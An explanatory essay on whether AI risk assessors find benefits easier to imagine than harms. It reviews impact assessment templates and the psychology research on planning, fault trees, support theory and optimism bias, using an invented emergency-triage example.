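# Imagining benefits and anticipating harms in AI risk assessment

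## What a risk assessment asks people to imagine

Prospective risk assessment means judging what harm a system could do, and how likely that harm is, before anyone uses it. For artificial intelligence (AI), the people who build a system or plan to use it do most of this work. They have to imagine much of what could happen because a new system has no history of use, and they usually have to describe good outcomes as well as bad ones. Many people think good outcomes come to mind more easily, so assessors identify harms late, describe them vaguely or miss them altogether. This claim is called the benefit-harm asymmetry. A benefit story is a causal account of how a system leads to a good outcome, and a harm story is a causal account of how it leads to a bad one.

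Few people dispute that harms are hard to foresee. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, call predicting an AI system's consequences inherently difficult. But benefits could be just as hard to foresee, so the claim that harms are harder requires a comparison of the two.

### Where assessors write it down

An impact assessment is a structured document that describes a system's expected effects on people and society. The team building the system or the organisation that will use it completes the assessment, ideally during design and again before release. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes formats ranging from open-ended questionnaires to graded score-cards. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) reports that there were 38 distinct methods by 2021. According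 to *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), an assessment typically covers intended use and benefits first, then risks, then ways of reducing them.

How much room benefits and harms each get depends heavily on the form. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a product team fills in a table with one row for each stakeholder (a person or group with some connection to the system) and adjacent columns for potential benefits and potential harms. Later questions deal with limitations, failures and misuse, so the form as a whole leans towards harm, by design. The accompanying *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) has one question to help teams think of benefits and several pages of prompts about harms, with questions under thirteen headings. The guide's stated reason is that it is "often difficult to think of ways the system might negatively impact stakeholders", but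 it contains no data on whether harms are harder to think of than benefits.

Canadian federal departments must complete an assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, which officials answer when design begins and again before the system goes into production. The government's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Officials describe the expected benefits in their own words. For harms, they rate the possible impact on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, each on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain each rating.

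The European Union's AI Act goes further in the same direction. *Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain lenders and insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The assessment must set out the specific risks of harm to each group of people likely to be affected, but it does not have to cover benefits. The duty will apply to such systems from 2 December 2027, under a revised timetable that the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Because of these requirements, the assessments would list more harms than benefits, whichever their writers found easier to imagine.

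An impact statement is a much shorter text, a passage in a research paper about the possible social consequences of the work. The researchers write it themselves when they submit the paper. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began asking for these statements with its 2020 submissions. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes the request, which covered "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure".

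Developers also write model cards, short standard documents that they publish with a model and can revise later. A card covers the model's uses, training, tests and limitations. It normally has no section on benefits, and the closest equivalent is the description of uses. Harms appear mainly under limitations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards when they release major models. These are long reports, mostly on safety tests and safeguards. Much of a system card is about harm by design, and it covers benefits mainly by describing what the model can do.

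A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. The developer or operator prepares the case before the system goes into use, and a regulator or internal reviewer examines it. The writer must argue that serious harm will not happen, so benefits hardly matter. The imaginative work is finding defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the argument.

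### An invented case: ranking patients in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital plans to give its emergency nurses an AI assistant that ranks waiting patients by urgency. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classes AI that prioritises emergency department patients as high-risk.

One sentence is enough to describe the benefit. The assistant reads each patient's symptoms and vital signs on arrival and puts the most urgent cases at the top of the list, so a man having a heart attack sees a doctor in five minutes instead of forty.

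A team that has just written this may list the matching harm as "rankings may be inaccurate or biased", which names a kind of harm but doesn't describe a patient. An equally detailed harm story has to specify who is hurt, how, under what conditions, and who would notice. For example, a 78-year-old woman with diabetes comes in feeling sick and tired because she is having a heart attack. The assistant ranks her low because nearly all the heart attacks in its training records involved chest pain. On a quiet evening the nurse would have taken a second look at her, but the department is full and the nurse follows the list. The woman waits three hours and her heart suffers permanent damage. Her chart shows a long wait on a busy night. Nobody connects the wait with the assistant unless someone later compares its rankings with the final diagnoses.

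Boyarskaya and colleagues similarly want an account of harm to cover who is at risk, what they could lose (well-being, opportunities, dignity), and how and why the harm would happen. Adding whether anyone would notice the harm is useful, because a harm that no one notices won't be recorded for later assessors to learn from.

The benefit story also leaves out steps. The ranking has to be right, the nurse has to act on it, and a doctor has to be free. Readers tend to accept these omissions, perhaps because they can fill the gaps from the system's purpose. On Microsoft's form, a team describes that purpose, and then who will use the system, for what task and where for each intended use, before it reaches the table of benefits and harms. By then the team has written most of a benefit story. The questions about failure and misuse, which would supply the parts of a harm story, come after the table.

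### Five versions of the asymmetry

"Benefits come more easily than harms" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Version | Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | Harms take longer to think of | Time until each idea arrives |
| Number | People list fewer harms | Distinct items, after merging duplicates |
| Detail | People describe harms more vaguely | How many of the parts (who, route, conditions, who would notice) each story contains |
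| Believed probability | People judge harms less likely than they are | Stated probabilities against how often the harms occur |
| Space | Harms get less room in the document | Words, pages or sections |

Psychologists often study how easily and quickly examples come to mind, which they call fluency. A common measure is the number of examples a person lists in a fixed time, but this mixes how easily examples come to mind with how many the person can think of. The hospital's team might need one minute to list three benefits and ten minutes to list three harms. A two-minute limit would then produce unequal lists, even though the team would list as many harms as benefits if it had an afternoon.

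The other versions come apart as well. Microsoft's guide contains a worked example about a system that allocates hospital beds, and for a patient awaiting planned surgery it records two benefits and two harms. The benefits are a better idea of the length of the stay and a better chance to plan for things like childcare. Each harm is a full sentence with a cause and a consequence, for instance that beds allocated without human approval could compromise a patient's recovery when the prediction is wrong. The numbers are equal, and the harms get more detail and more space. (It is a teaching example, written with the prompts to hand, so it is no evidence of what teams do unaided.)

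The evidence from model cards is more mixed. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from 2022 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Among the top 1,000 cards, 22.1% had a limitations section and 71.0% had a section on training. The limitations sections that did exist averaged 151 words, close to the 168 for training. Limitations therefore look neglected if we count the sections, but much less so if we measure their length. The paper also cites an internal study of Hugging Face's users, which identified limitations and uses as the hardest sections to write. The difficulty of the uses section suggests that benefits aren't simply easier to describe than harms.

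Believed probability differs somewhat from the other four versions because readers can't judge it from the document alone. A team could describe thirty harms in detail and still think each one a tenth as likely as it really is. Optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself or one's project than the evidence warrants, would appear in this version even if the other four were false.

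### Harms nobody imagined and harms nobody reported

Suppose the hospital's finished assessment lists six benefits and one harm, "possible ranking errors". The team may not have thought of any other harms, or it may have thought of them and left them out. Boyarskaya and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation. They conjecture that "failures of imagination", a phrase they take from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, are often why researchers do not anticipate harms. But their own reading of 35 papers accepted at NeurIPS also points to the second, since they found some researchers treating the impact statement as a "sales pitch".

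Incentives can shorten a list of harms in less obvious ways. The Government of Canada converts the answers on its form into one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and departments must publish the final results. An official who rates a possible harm to health as "very high" may therefore create extra work for the project and put a worrying statement on a public website. Legal liability creates a similar incentive in a company. A detailed harm story is evidence that the company foresaw the harm, so a cautious lawyer may prefer "possible ranking errors" to the story of the woman with diabetes. The document then omits detail that the team did imagine.

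In its template, the Government of Canada instructs officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, an unknown risk therefore counts as low. The rule is stricter on the mitigation questions, where a lower score means less credit for safeguards. The template also has a question about the consequence of not deploying the system, with five ready-made answers, such as a service that costs too much or arrives too late. Each amounts to a benefit of deployment that officials can select without having to imagine it.

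Johnson and Heidari had 38 students in an AI ethics course complete one of three published templates for an imagined video chatbot. Each student named the three most important issues before and after completing the template. Afterwards, five students who had used Microsoft's template, which has a question on stereotyping, named stereotyping as a new concern. No student who used another template did. So the wording of a template can change which harms people report. It is harder to say whether it changed what the students could imagine, because the questionnaire had room for only three issues. It couldn't distinguish a student who had initially thought of stereotyping but ranked it fourth from one who had never thought of it.

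There may also be few harms to find. If the hospital were assessing a spell checker for its staff newsletter, a list of six benefits and one harm could be about right.

The finished document isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A researcher could ask team members to write down harms privately and anonymously, then compare their notes with the version they sign. Harms that appear only in the notes are ones the team imagined but did not report. Comparing the notes with a list from knowledgeable outsiders would suggest what the team failed to imagine. If the outsiders have nothing to add, the team's list may be short because there are few harms. The right remedy also depends on the explanation. A premortem, in which a team assumes its plan has failed and lists the reasons, could add harms to the private notes without changing the signed version.

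### What an accurate assessment would look like

Microsoft tells its teams that a stakeholder may have several harms and no benefits, or neither, so a team doesn't need to list equal numbers of each. The ranking assistant, for example, might help most patients a little and injure a few badly. Requiring equal numbers would only lead the team to pad one of the lists.

An assessment is accurate to the extent that it matches what happens when people use the system. Part of accuracy is coverage, the share of actual outcomes that the assessors foresaw. For example, the hospital's team might list six benefits and six harms. If careful records a year later show five benefits, all on the list, and twelve harms, four of them on the list, then the team foresaw every benefit that occurred but only a third of the harms. This difference in coverage is a skew, even though the team listed as many harms as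 benefits. Severity also matters, since missing one death is worse than missing ten short delays.

The other part is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the team gave each of twenty harms a one-in-ten chance of occurring within the year, about two should occur. If eight do, the team probably underestimated the probability of harm, unless the eight share a single cause. The same test applies to the benefits, and a team that is overconfident about both has a different problem from one that is wrong only about harm.

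Scoring real assessments this way is awkward, partly because a good warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If the hospital responds to the story of the woman with diabetes by having a nurse recheck every low-ranked patient over seventy, the harm may never occur, and a naive count would treat the team's prediction as wrong. It helps to forecast what would happen if the department used the assistant without the recheck, and to look at hospitals that do use it that way. Harms that nobody notices are a worse problem for the method, because they are counted as harms that did not happen and so make a complacent assessment look good. One hospital's records also provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. For these, an alternative is to check whether independent people with different knowledge find serious harms that the team missed, but this is a weaker test because they may all miss the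 same one.

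## Theories of why benefits, or harms, come to mind first

There are at least four possible reasons why benefits might come to mind more easily than harms. A system's design already includes an account of its benefits, many harms depend on people outside the team, the team wants its project to go ahead, and people who like a technology tend to see less risk in it. All four could operate at once, but they lead to different predictions. For example, an outsider with nothing to gain should help if the cause is the team's wishes, but should help much less if the cause is the design. There is also a good case that harms come to mind first.

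### The plan already contains the benefit

Benefits may come to mind first because a team builds a system for a purpose, so it has worked out at least one path to a good outcome before anyone asks about impacts. Harms are unplanned, so an assessor has to search for each one separately. In a medical system, for example, they can come from a wrong reading, a tired nurse or a kind of patient the designers never met. This explanation assumes that people judge an outcome more likely when they can easily construct a path to it, and that retracing a known path is easier than finding a new one.

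In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed a mechanism for the first premise. They suggested that people often answer questions about the future by mentally simulating what might happen. A person starts from the present situation, imagines how it unfolds, and judges how probable an outcome is by how easily they reach it. This heuristic, or mental shortcut, works well when easily imagined outcomes are also the common ones.

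Their evidence came from how people imagine undoing the past. They gave about 120 students a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager drives a truck into his car at a junction, and asked how his family would complete the thought "If only...". In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work unusually early. Among students who read about the unusual route, 33 changed the route and 2 changed the time. Among those who read about the early departure, 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time. Nobody imagined him reaching the junction two or three seconds earlier, which would also have saved him.

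In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment on the simulation heuristic, students changed the story of a past accident mostly by removing something unusual, which Kahneman and Tversky call a downhill change. They rarely added something unusual, an uphill change. A plan is downhill all the way, since each step can reasonably be expected to go as intended, while the surprises that make plans fail are uphill changes. Kahneman and Tversky therefore expected the heuristic to favour outcomes with one plausible route over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, and so to make plans look too safe. They offered this as a hypothesis and said that research was lacking. Because their experiment was about a past accident, it supports the rule about downhill changes better than it supports the conclusion about plans.

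To test directly whether knowing a system's purpose makes its benefits easier to imagine, researchers could describe the same system to two groups, telling one group what it is for and the other only how it works. If knowing the purpose does help, the first group should list benefits sooner than the second, while both groups should take about the same time to list harms.

### One plan and many accidents

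The hospital's ranking assistant shows how far this could mislead an assessor. Suppose that shorter waits for urgent patients in the first year depend on five things. Staff record symptoms properly, the assistant ranks patients sensibly, nurses look at the ranking, they act on it, and enough doctors are free. Give each a 95% chance. Suppose also that there are twenty separate routes to serious harm, each with a 2% chance of occurring during the year. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is general:

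- Chance that all five steps succeed: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%.
- Chance of at least one harm: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

A reader who sees five nearly certain steps will probably feel more than 77% sure of the benefit. Kahneman and Tversky noticed informally that a story's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links, and here the weakest link is 95% likely. The harms look negligible because each of the twenty stories almost certainly won't happen, and a reader who dismisses them one at a time overlooks the 33% chance that at least one will.

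People also seem to combine probabilities badly when they consider several alternatives together. "A or B" must be at least as likely as A alone, but Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often violate this rule. The errors fitted a process like averaging. An assessor who averaged twenty harms at 2% each would put the chance of at least one of them happening at 2%, and adding an even less likely harm to the list would lower the estimate.

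Both results assume independence, meaning that whether one step succeeds, or one harm occurs, doesn't change the chances of the others. This is unlikely in a hospital, where a crowded evening makes several harms more likely at once. Similarly, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables were too close together.

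Dependence affects the chance of harm much more than the chance of the benefit. The chance that all five steps succeed stays between 75% and 95% however the steps are related. The chance of at least one harm could be as low as 2%, if all twenty always happen together, or as high as 40%, if no two ever happen together. The expected number of harms is 0.4 either way, so when harms tend to happen together, fewer years have any harm, but those years have more harms on average.

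The same calculation applies to good outcomes. Twenty unplanned benefits at 2% each would also give a 33% chance of at least one, and an assessor would be just as likely to dismiss them. The argument is about the difference between planned and unplanned outcomes, and it favours benefits only because the planned outcome of most projects is a benefit.

### Harms that are missing from the list

An assessor could avoid some of these errors by allowing for harms that nobody has named. In an experiment published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people allow enough for unnamed problems. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of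 every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the six main branches missing. If these students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it, as the figures that Slovic and colleagues give in their 1980 account show:

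| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% among students who saw the first pruned tree.

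Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students about 16%, though the groups of mechanics were very small. Experience may help, but well over half of the error remained. A second study repeated the result and also found, more importantly for risk assessment, that people who saw a pruned tree judged it less likely that the car would fail to start at all. By analogy, a short list of harms could make a whole system look safer.

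Alternatively, participants may have trusted the researchers to list the main causes, so a small "other" category would have been a sensible guess. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this possibility by varying how credible the cover story was. They also tested whether people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to, and whether they failed to think of the missing causes. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that uncertainty about the branches could add to it.

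Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such results. In their theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, roughly the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of description A against an alternative B is

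s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Replacing a general description with a list of its members is called unpacking, and it usually increases support. Brenner and Koehler put the distinction as one between explicit disjunctions, which list their components, and implicit ones, which do not.

Suppose a nurse manager's support for "the assistant harms someone" is 2 and for "it harms nobody" is 18. The judged probability of harm is 2/20, or 10%. If someone unpacks the harm into four specific accidents, each with a support of 1.5, support for harm rises to 6 and its judged probability to 6/24, or 25%, although the manager has learned nothing new about the assistant. Unpacking the safe outcome instead would lower the judged probability of harm. According to the theory, then, a more specific description raises the judged probability of a benefit or a harm alike, and in a typical project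 the benefit is described more specifically.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that physicians given brief clinical cases also discounted unspecified possibilities. When there are only two possibilities, the theory requires their judged probabilities to add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, later found totals both above and below that.

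Unpacking a category doesn't always raise its judged probability. In later experiments on the choice of examples, listing typical members left the judged probability unchanged, and listing atypical members lowered it. People may already have the typical members in mind when they read the general label, while strange examples may draw their attention to weak cases. A form that lists far-fetched harms might therefore make a system seem safer than a form that just asks about "harm". The fault-tree result is good evidence that people neglect what a list leaves out, but a longer list won't necessarily correct this neglect.

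### What other people do with the system

The designers of the ranking assistant control how it ranks patients, but not whether a nurse stops checking the rankings after three months without problems or a patient learns to exaggerate symptoms to move up the list. If many harms depend on choices like these, the team has to imagine people it may never have met, who have their own purposes. It can't interview someone who hasn't yet thought of misusing the system. The intended benefit also depends on other people, but the team chose those users and can ask them what they want.

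Slovic and colleagues give examples from older technologies. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems because they were poorly trained and the control room was badly designed. In another example, people built more on flood plains because dams and levees made them feel safe. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. An engineer who calculated only how often the river would overflow would have missed this increase.

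A team may also conclude that harm is not its concern because the harm depends on other people. According to one impact statement that Boyarskaya and colleagues read, benefit or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users". That is true of most technology, but a team that stops there may never consider how those users could cause harm. If harms are harder to imagine than benefits mainly because they involve unfamiliar people, the gap should be largest for systems open to anyone and smallest for those that run with little human involvement, such as software that controls a pump. People who handle complaints or investigate abuse should also find harms faster than designers do.

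### Wanting the project to go ahead

People who have spent two years on a system usually want to see it used. Incentives can lead them to leave known harms out of a document, but wanting the system to be used can also make them search less thoroughly for harms. Someone who hopes to conclude that a system is safe can stop looking after a few reassuring thoughts and honestly report finding little. This hope may also affect what people count as a harm. Boyarskaya and colleagues found statements that treated the adoption of a technology as a benefit in itself, and others that used "harm" to mean an obstacle to deployment.

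A developer's confidence that a system is safe may come from a misleading sample rather than from a motive to believe it. Most drivers think they are better than average, and Slovic and colleagues point out that drivers' experience seems to confirm this, because even poor drivers make trip after trip without an accident. A developer who has run a system a thousand times without incident is in a similar position, and someone with the same experience but no stake in the project might be just as confident.

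An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving all participants the same information and randomly assigning some to earn a bonus if the project went ahead and others to earn one if it did not. If people's wishes affect what they think of, the second group should list more harms than the first, even in private notes that cannot affect the decision. If participants with no bonus still think of benefits more easily, the asymmetry has another cause.

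### How liking a technology lowers its perceived risk

Liking a technology may also affect how risky people judge it to be, even when they don't want a particular decision about it. People who rate a technology as more beneficial tend to rate it as less risky. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that among real technologies, risk and benefit probably rise together, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. The paper's proposed explanation for the ratings, the affect heuristic, is that people derive both from a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

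In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. The correlation between risk and benefit within each student's ratings averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

In the second experiment, over 200 students at the University of Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. The text that described nuclear power as low in risk reduced its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits. Individual responses were less consistent. The texts changed the intended rating in the intended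 direction in only half of the trials, and in 45% of those the other rating moved the opposite way.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that benefits were high lowered risk ratings by about 0.6 points, and reading that risks were high lowered benefit ratings by about a point, but reading that benefits were low did not raise risk ratings. Apart from that exception, the inverse relationship is fairly solid, but its cause is less certain. Efendic and colleagues note that neither their experiment nor the original shows that a feeling connects the two ratings, and that people could be making a more deliberate inference.

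In an impact assessment, a persuasive account of shorter waits could make the ranking assistant seem safer without any evidence about its safety. If so, teams that describe the benefits first should rate the same harms as less likely than teams that start with the harms. The heuristic also works in reverse, so an opponent of hospital AI should underrate its benefits. Liking therefore explains a skew in favour of benefits only among people who like the system. It is also a much better explanation of how likely people think harms are than of how quickly or in what detail they think of them.

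### Why harms might come first

Baumeister and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed a large body of psychological research on emotions, close relationships, learning and other subjects. They concluded that bad events generally affect people more than comparable good ones, and that people process bad information more thoroughly. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, argued that people also have more varied and complex ideas about negative things than about positive ones. If so, assessors should find harms easier to list and tell apart than benefits. Most of this research, though, deals with how people respond to events that have happened or information already in front of them, which is different from thinking of harms unaided.

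When students and members of an American civic organisation estimated how often 41 causes of death occur, they overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimated quiet ones such as diabetes and stroke. News coverage had the same slant. Slovic and colleagues report that disease killed almost 100 times as many Americans as homicide did, but two newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease. Discussion alone can make a remote danger easier to imagine. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) told the public about hypothetical risks from new organisms, and soon regretted it as the scariest scenarios drew the most publicity. Disasters involving AI are at least as easy to dramatise as those scenarios were.

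Breaking something is also simpler than building it. The ranking assistant produces its benefit only if all five steps succeed, so a critic needs to name only one that fails. A critic can think of "the ranking is wrong" in a second, without knowing how to build a good ranking. The calculation that made the harms look neglected can therefore also explain why objections are easy to think of. A supporter of the benefit-harm asymmetry can reply that a failed step isn't yet a harm. If the ranking is wrong and the nurse notices, the hospital has only lost a benefit. More steps have to follow before a patient is injured, and vague assessments leave those steps out.

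In *Why pessimism sounds smart*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, argues that optimism often sounds naive because it requires belief in future breakthroughs that nobody can yet specify. A careful person who considers only proven solutions will see the problems but not the inventions that may solve them. For example, an engineer in 1880 could easily have predicted that electricity would start fires and kill people, but predicting the MRI scanner would have required physics that did not yet exist. On this view, assessors of a general-purpose AI model should find its benefits harder to foresee than its harms, because the model has no single planned benefit to start from.

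Crawford's argument is persuasive about distant benefits, but some harms are just as hard to foresee. Slovic and colleagues point out that the insecticide DDT was in wide use before scientists had considered its side effects. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology, as saying that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and this principle applies equally to good and bad consequences.

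### Observations on which the two views differ

Under both views, harms could come to mind more easily, relative to benefits, for a general-purpose technology than for a narrow one. Finding that people struggle to imagine the benefits of a general-purpose model would therefore do little to show which view is right. A narrow system with a stated purpose is a better test, particularly if the assessors have nothing to gain from the system.

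| Observation | If benefits come more easily | If harms come more easily |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral people list outcomes of a narrow system | Benefits arrive sooner | Harms arrive sooner |
| They must turn each item into a full causal story | Harms take much longer to complete | Harms take no longer than benefits |
| They receive equally good checklists of typical benefits and harms | They add more harms they had missed | They add more benefits they had missed |
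| Someone later compares the lists with what happened | A larger share of the harms was unforeseen | A larger share of the benefits was unforeseen |

The second row matters because harms might lose any advantage once "it could be biased" no longer counts as an answer. Researchers would also need to include slow, undramatic harms. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to underestimate events that build up through small changes, so a study limited to dramatic harms such as explosions and killer robots would make harms look easier to imagine than they usually are. The wording of the question could also matter. People are often gloomy about their country's future, so asking what a system will do "to society" might bring out more harms than asking what it will do for its users.

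## Experiments on imagining good and bad futures

In most experiments on how people imagine the future, participants are asked about their own lives, and in a smaller number they are asked about their countries. Some experiments measure how many bad outcomes people can think of, and others measure how strongly people believe those outcomes will happen. The difference matters for the benefit-harm asymmetry because, in several experiments, people who had just described a bad future in detail made the same hopeful prediction as everyone else.

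### Comparing yourself with the average person

The American psychologist Neil Weinstein published the best-known early evidence for optimism bias in 1980. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (Kruger and Burrus, 2004) describes how he asked 258 students to compare their own chances of various events with other students' chances. On average, they rated their chances as above average for good events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and below average for bad ones, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. Because a group's average chances can't be better than its own average, the students seemed too optimistic as a group, though nobody could tell which of them were wrong.

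Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that unbiased people can produce this pattern, partly because very bad events are rare. Suppose an illness strikes 10 people in 100, and everyone knows who the ten will be. The average risk is 10%. Ninety people correctly say that their own risk is 10 percentage points below average, and ten correctly say that theirs is 90 points above it, so the differences cancel out. But if researchers use a short scale from −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"), the ninety might choose −1 and the ten +3. The average answer would then be −0.6, and the group would look optimistic although nobody had made a mistake. A small sample can make the group look even more optimistic, since it may include none of the ten.

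A survey of AI developers could go wrong in the same way. If serious accidents are rare, most developers who call their own product safer than average are right.

How common an event is also affects the comparison for a more psychological reason. Kruger and Burrus found that people were optimistic about common good events and rare bad ones, but pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. They attribute this partly to people thinking about their own chances and neglecting everyone else's. A student who knows she is unlikely to get a rare disease rates her risk as below average, forgetting that her classmates are just as unlikely to get it. If AI teams reason like this when they compare themselves with competitors, they will underestimate their relative risk of rare disasters and overestimate their relative risk of everyday faults.

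In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, Shepperd and colleagues (2013) argue that these objections apply mainly to group comparisons with other people, which is what Weinstein measured. They separate optimism relative to other people from optimism relative to an objective standard, and note that researchers can measure either in individuals or in groups. If a student predicts that she will finish an essay on Tuesday and she finishes on Friday, her optimism isn't an artefact of the scale.

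### Learning from good and bad news

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) studied how people revise their expectations. Nineteen participants lay in a brain scanner and estimated their chances of experiencing 80 bad events, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average probability for someone in similar circumstances, and in a second session they estimated all 80 again. In the paper's illustration, one participant estimates a 40% risk of cancer, learns that the average is 30%, and lowers the estimate to 31%. Another starts at 10%, sees the same average, and raises the estimate only to 14%.

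Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. The size of the original error also predicted the size of the revision about twice as strongly after good news as after bad (average regression coefficients of 0.72 and 0.33). Participants remembered both kinds of information equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. An AI team with the same habit would read that similar systems fail more often than it had assumed, remember the figure, and change its own estimate only a little.

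Shah, Harris and colleagues challenged the method in 2016, partly because it can misclassify good news as bad. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) gives the example of a person who puts their own chance of being robbed at 10% and the average person's at 40%. If the researchers then say the average is 30%, the analysis counts this as bad news because 30 is higher than 10, but for the participant it is good news because robbery is rarer than they thought. Shah and colleagues also reasoned that if the design of the task caused the asymmetry, positive events should reverse it. When they tested positive events, participants did revise their estimates more after bad news, which looks like pessimism.

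Garrett and Sharot replied that two earlier studies had asked participants to estimate the average, sorted the trials accordingly, and still found the asymmetry. They attributed the reversal to the choice of events. When most events on a list are uncommon, people have more room to lower their estimates than to raise them, and a lower estimate is good news about an illness but bad news about a party invitation. Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who revised at random. With the lists that Shah and colleagues had used, every simulated experiment showed a false bias. With lists of events whose probabilities centred on 50%, only 5% of the experiments did, about the rate expected by chance. In a new study of everyday events over the coming month, they found optimistic revision for good and bad events alike.

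Other researchers have found the asymmetry too. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, reported it among 51 participants after making the gaps between estimates and statistics more even. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, calculated how far each participant should have revised under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Participants revised more after good news, even though they should have revised slightly more after bad news.

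Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, then tested neutral events and found lopsided revision for these as well, in three preregistered studies with 300 participants in total. Nobody has a motive to be hopeful about a neutral event, so a bias there points to a fault in the method. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tried to repeat the result with 100 people and events like buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no bias. Their reanalysis of the earlier data supports their side less strongly than their title suggests. When they combined the experiments, three of four alternative analyses found no significant bias, but all three only just missed the usual threshold, and the fourth did find a bias.

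The asymmetry is probably real in some form, because it has survived several analyses and appeared in more than one laboratory. Its size is much less certain, since it depends on which events and statistics researchers choose, so nobody could use it to correct an AI team's estimates by a particular amount. It also concerns only how likely people believe events to be. The researchers supplied all the bad events, so participants never had to think of one.

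### Disregarding your own worst case

Predictions about finishing a task are easier to check, because researchers can wait and see when the task is finished. People often underestimate how long their own tasks will take even when similar tasks have overrun before, an error called the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people made this mistake about their own tasks but not about other people's, and that they based their predictions about their own tasks on a plan and paid less attention to relevant past experience. This fits the idea that a plan already contains a route to the good outcome.

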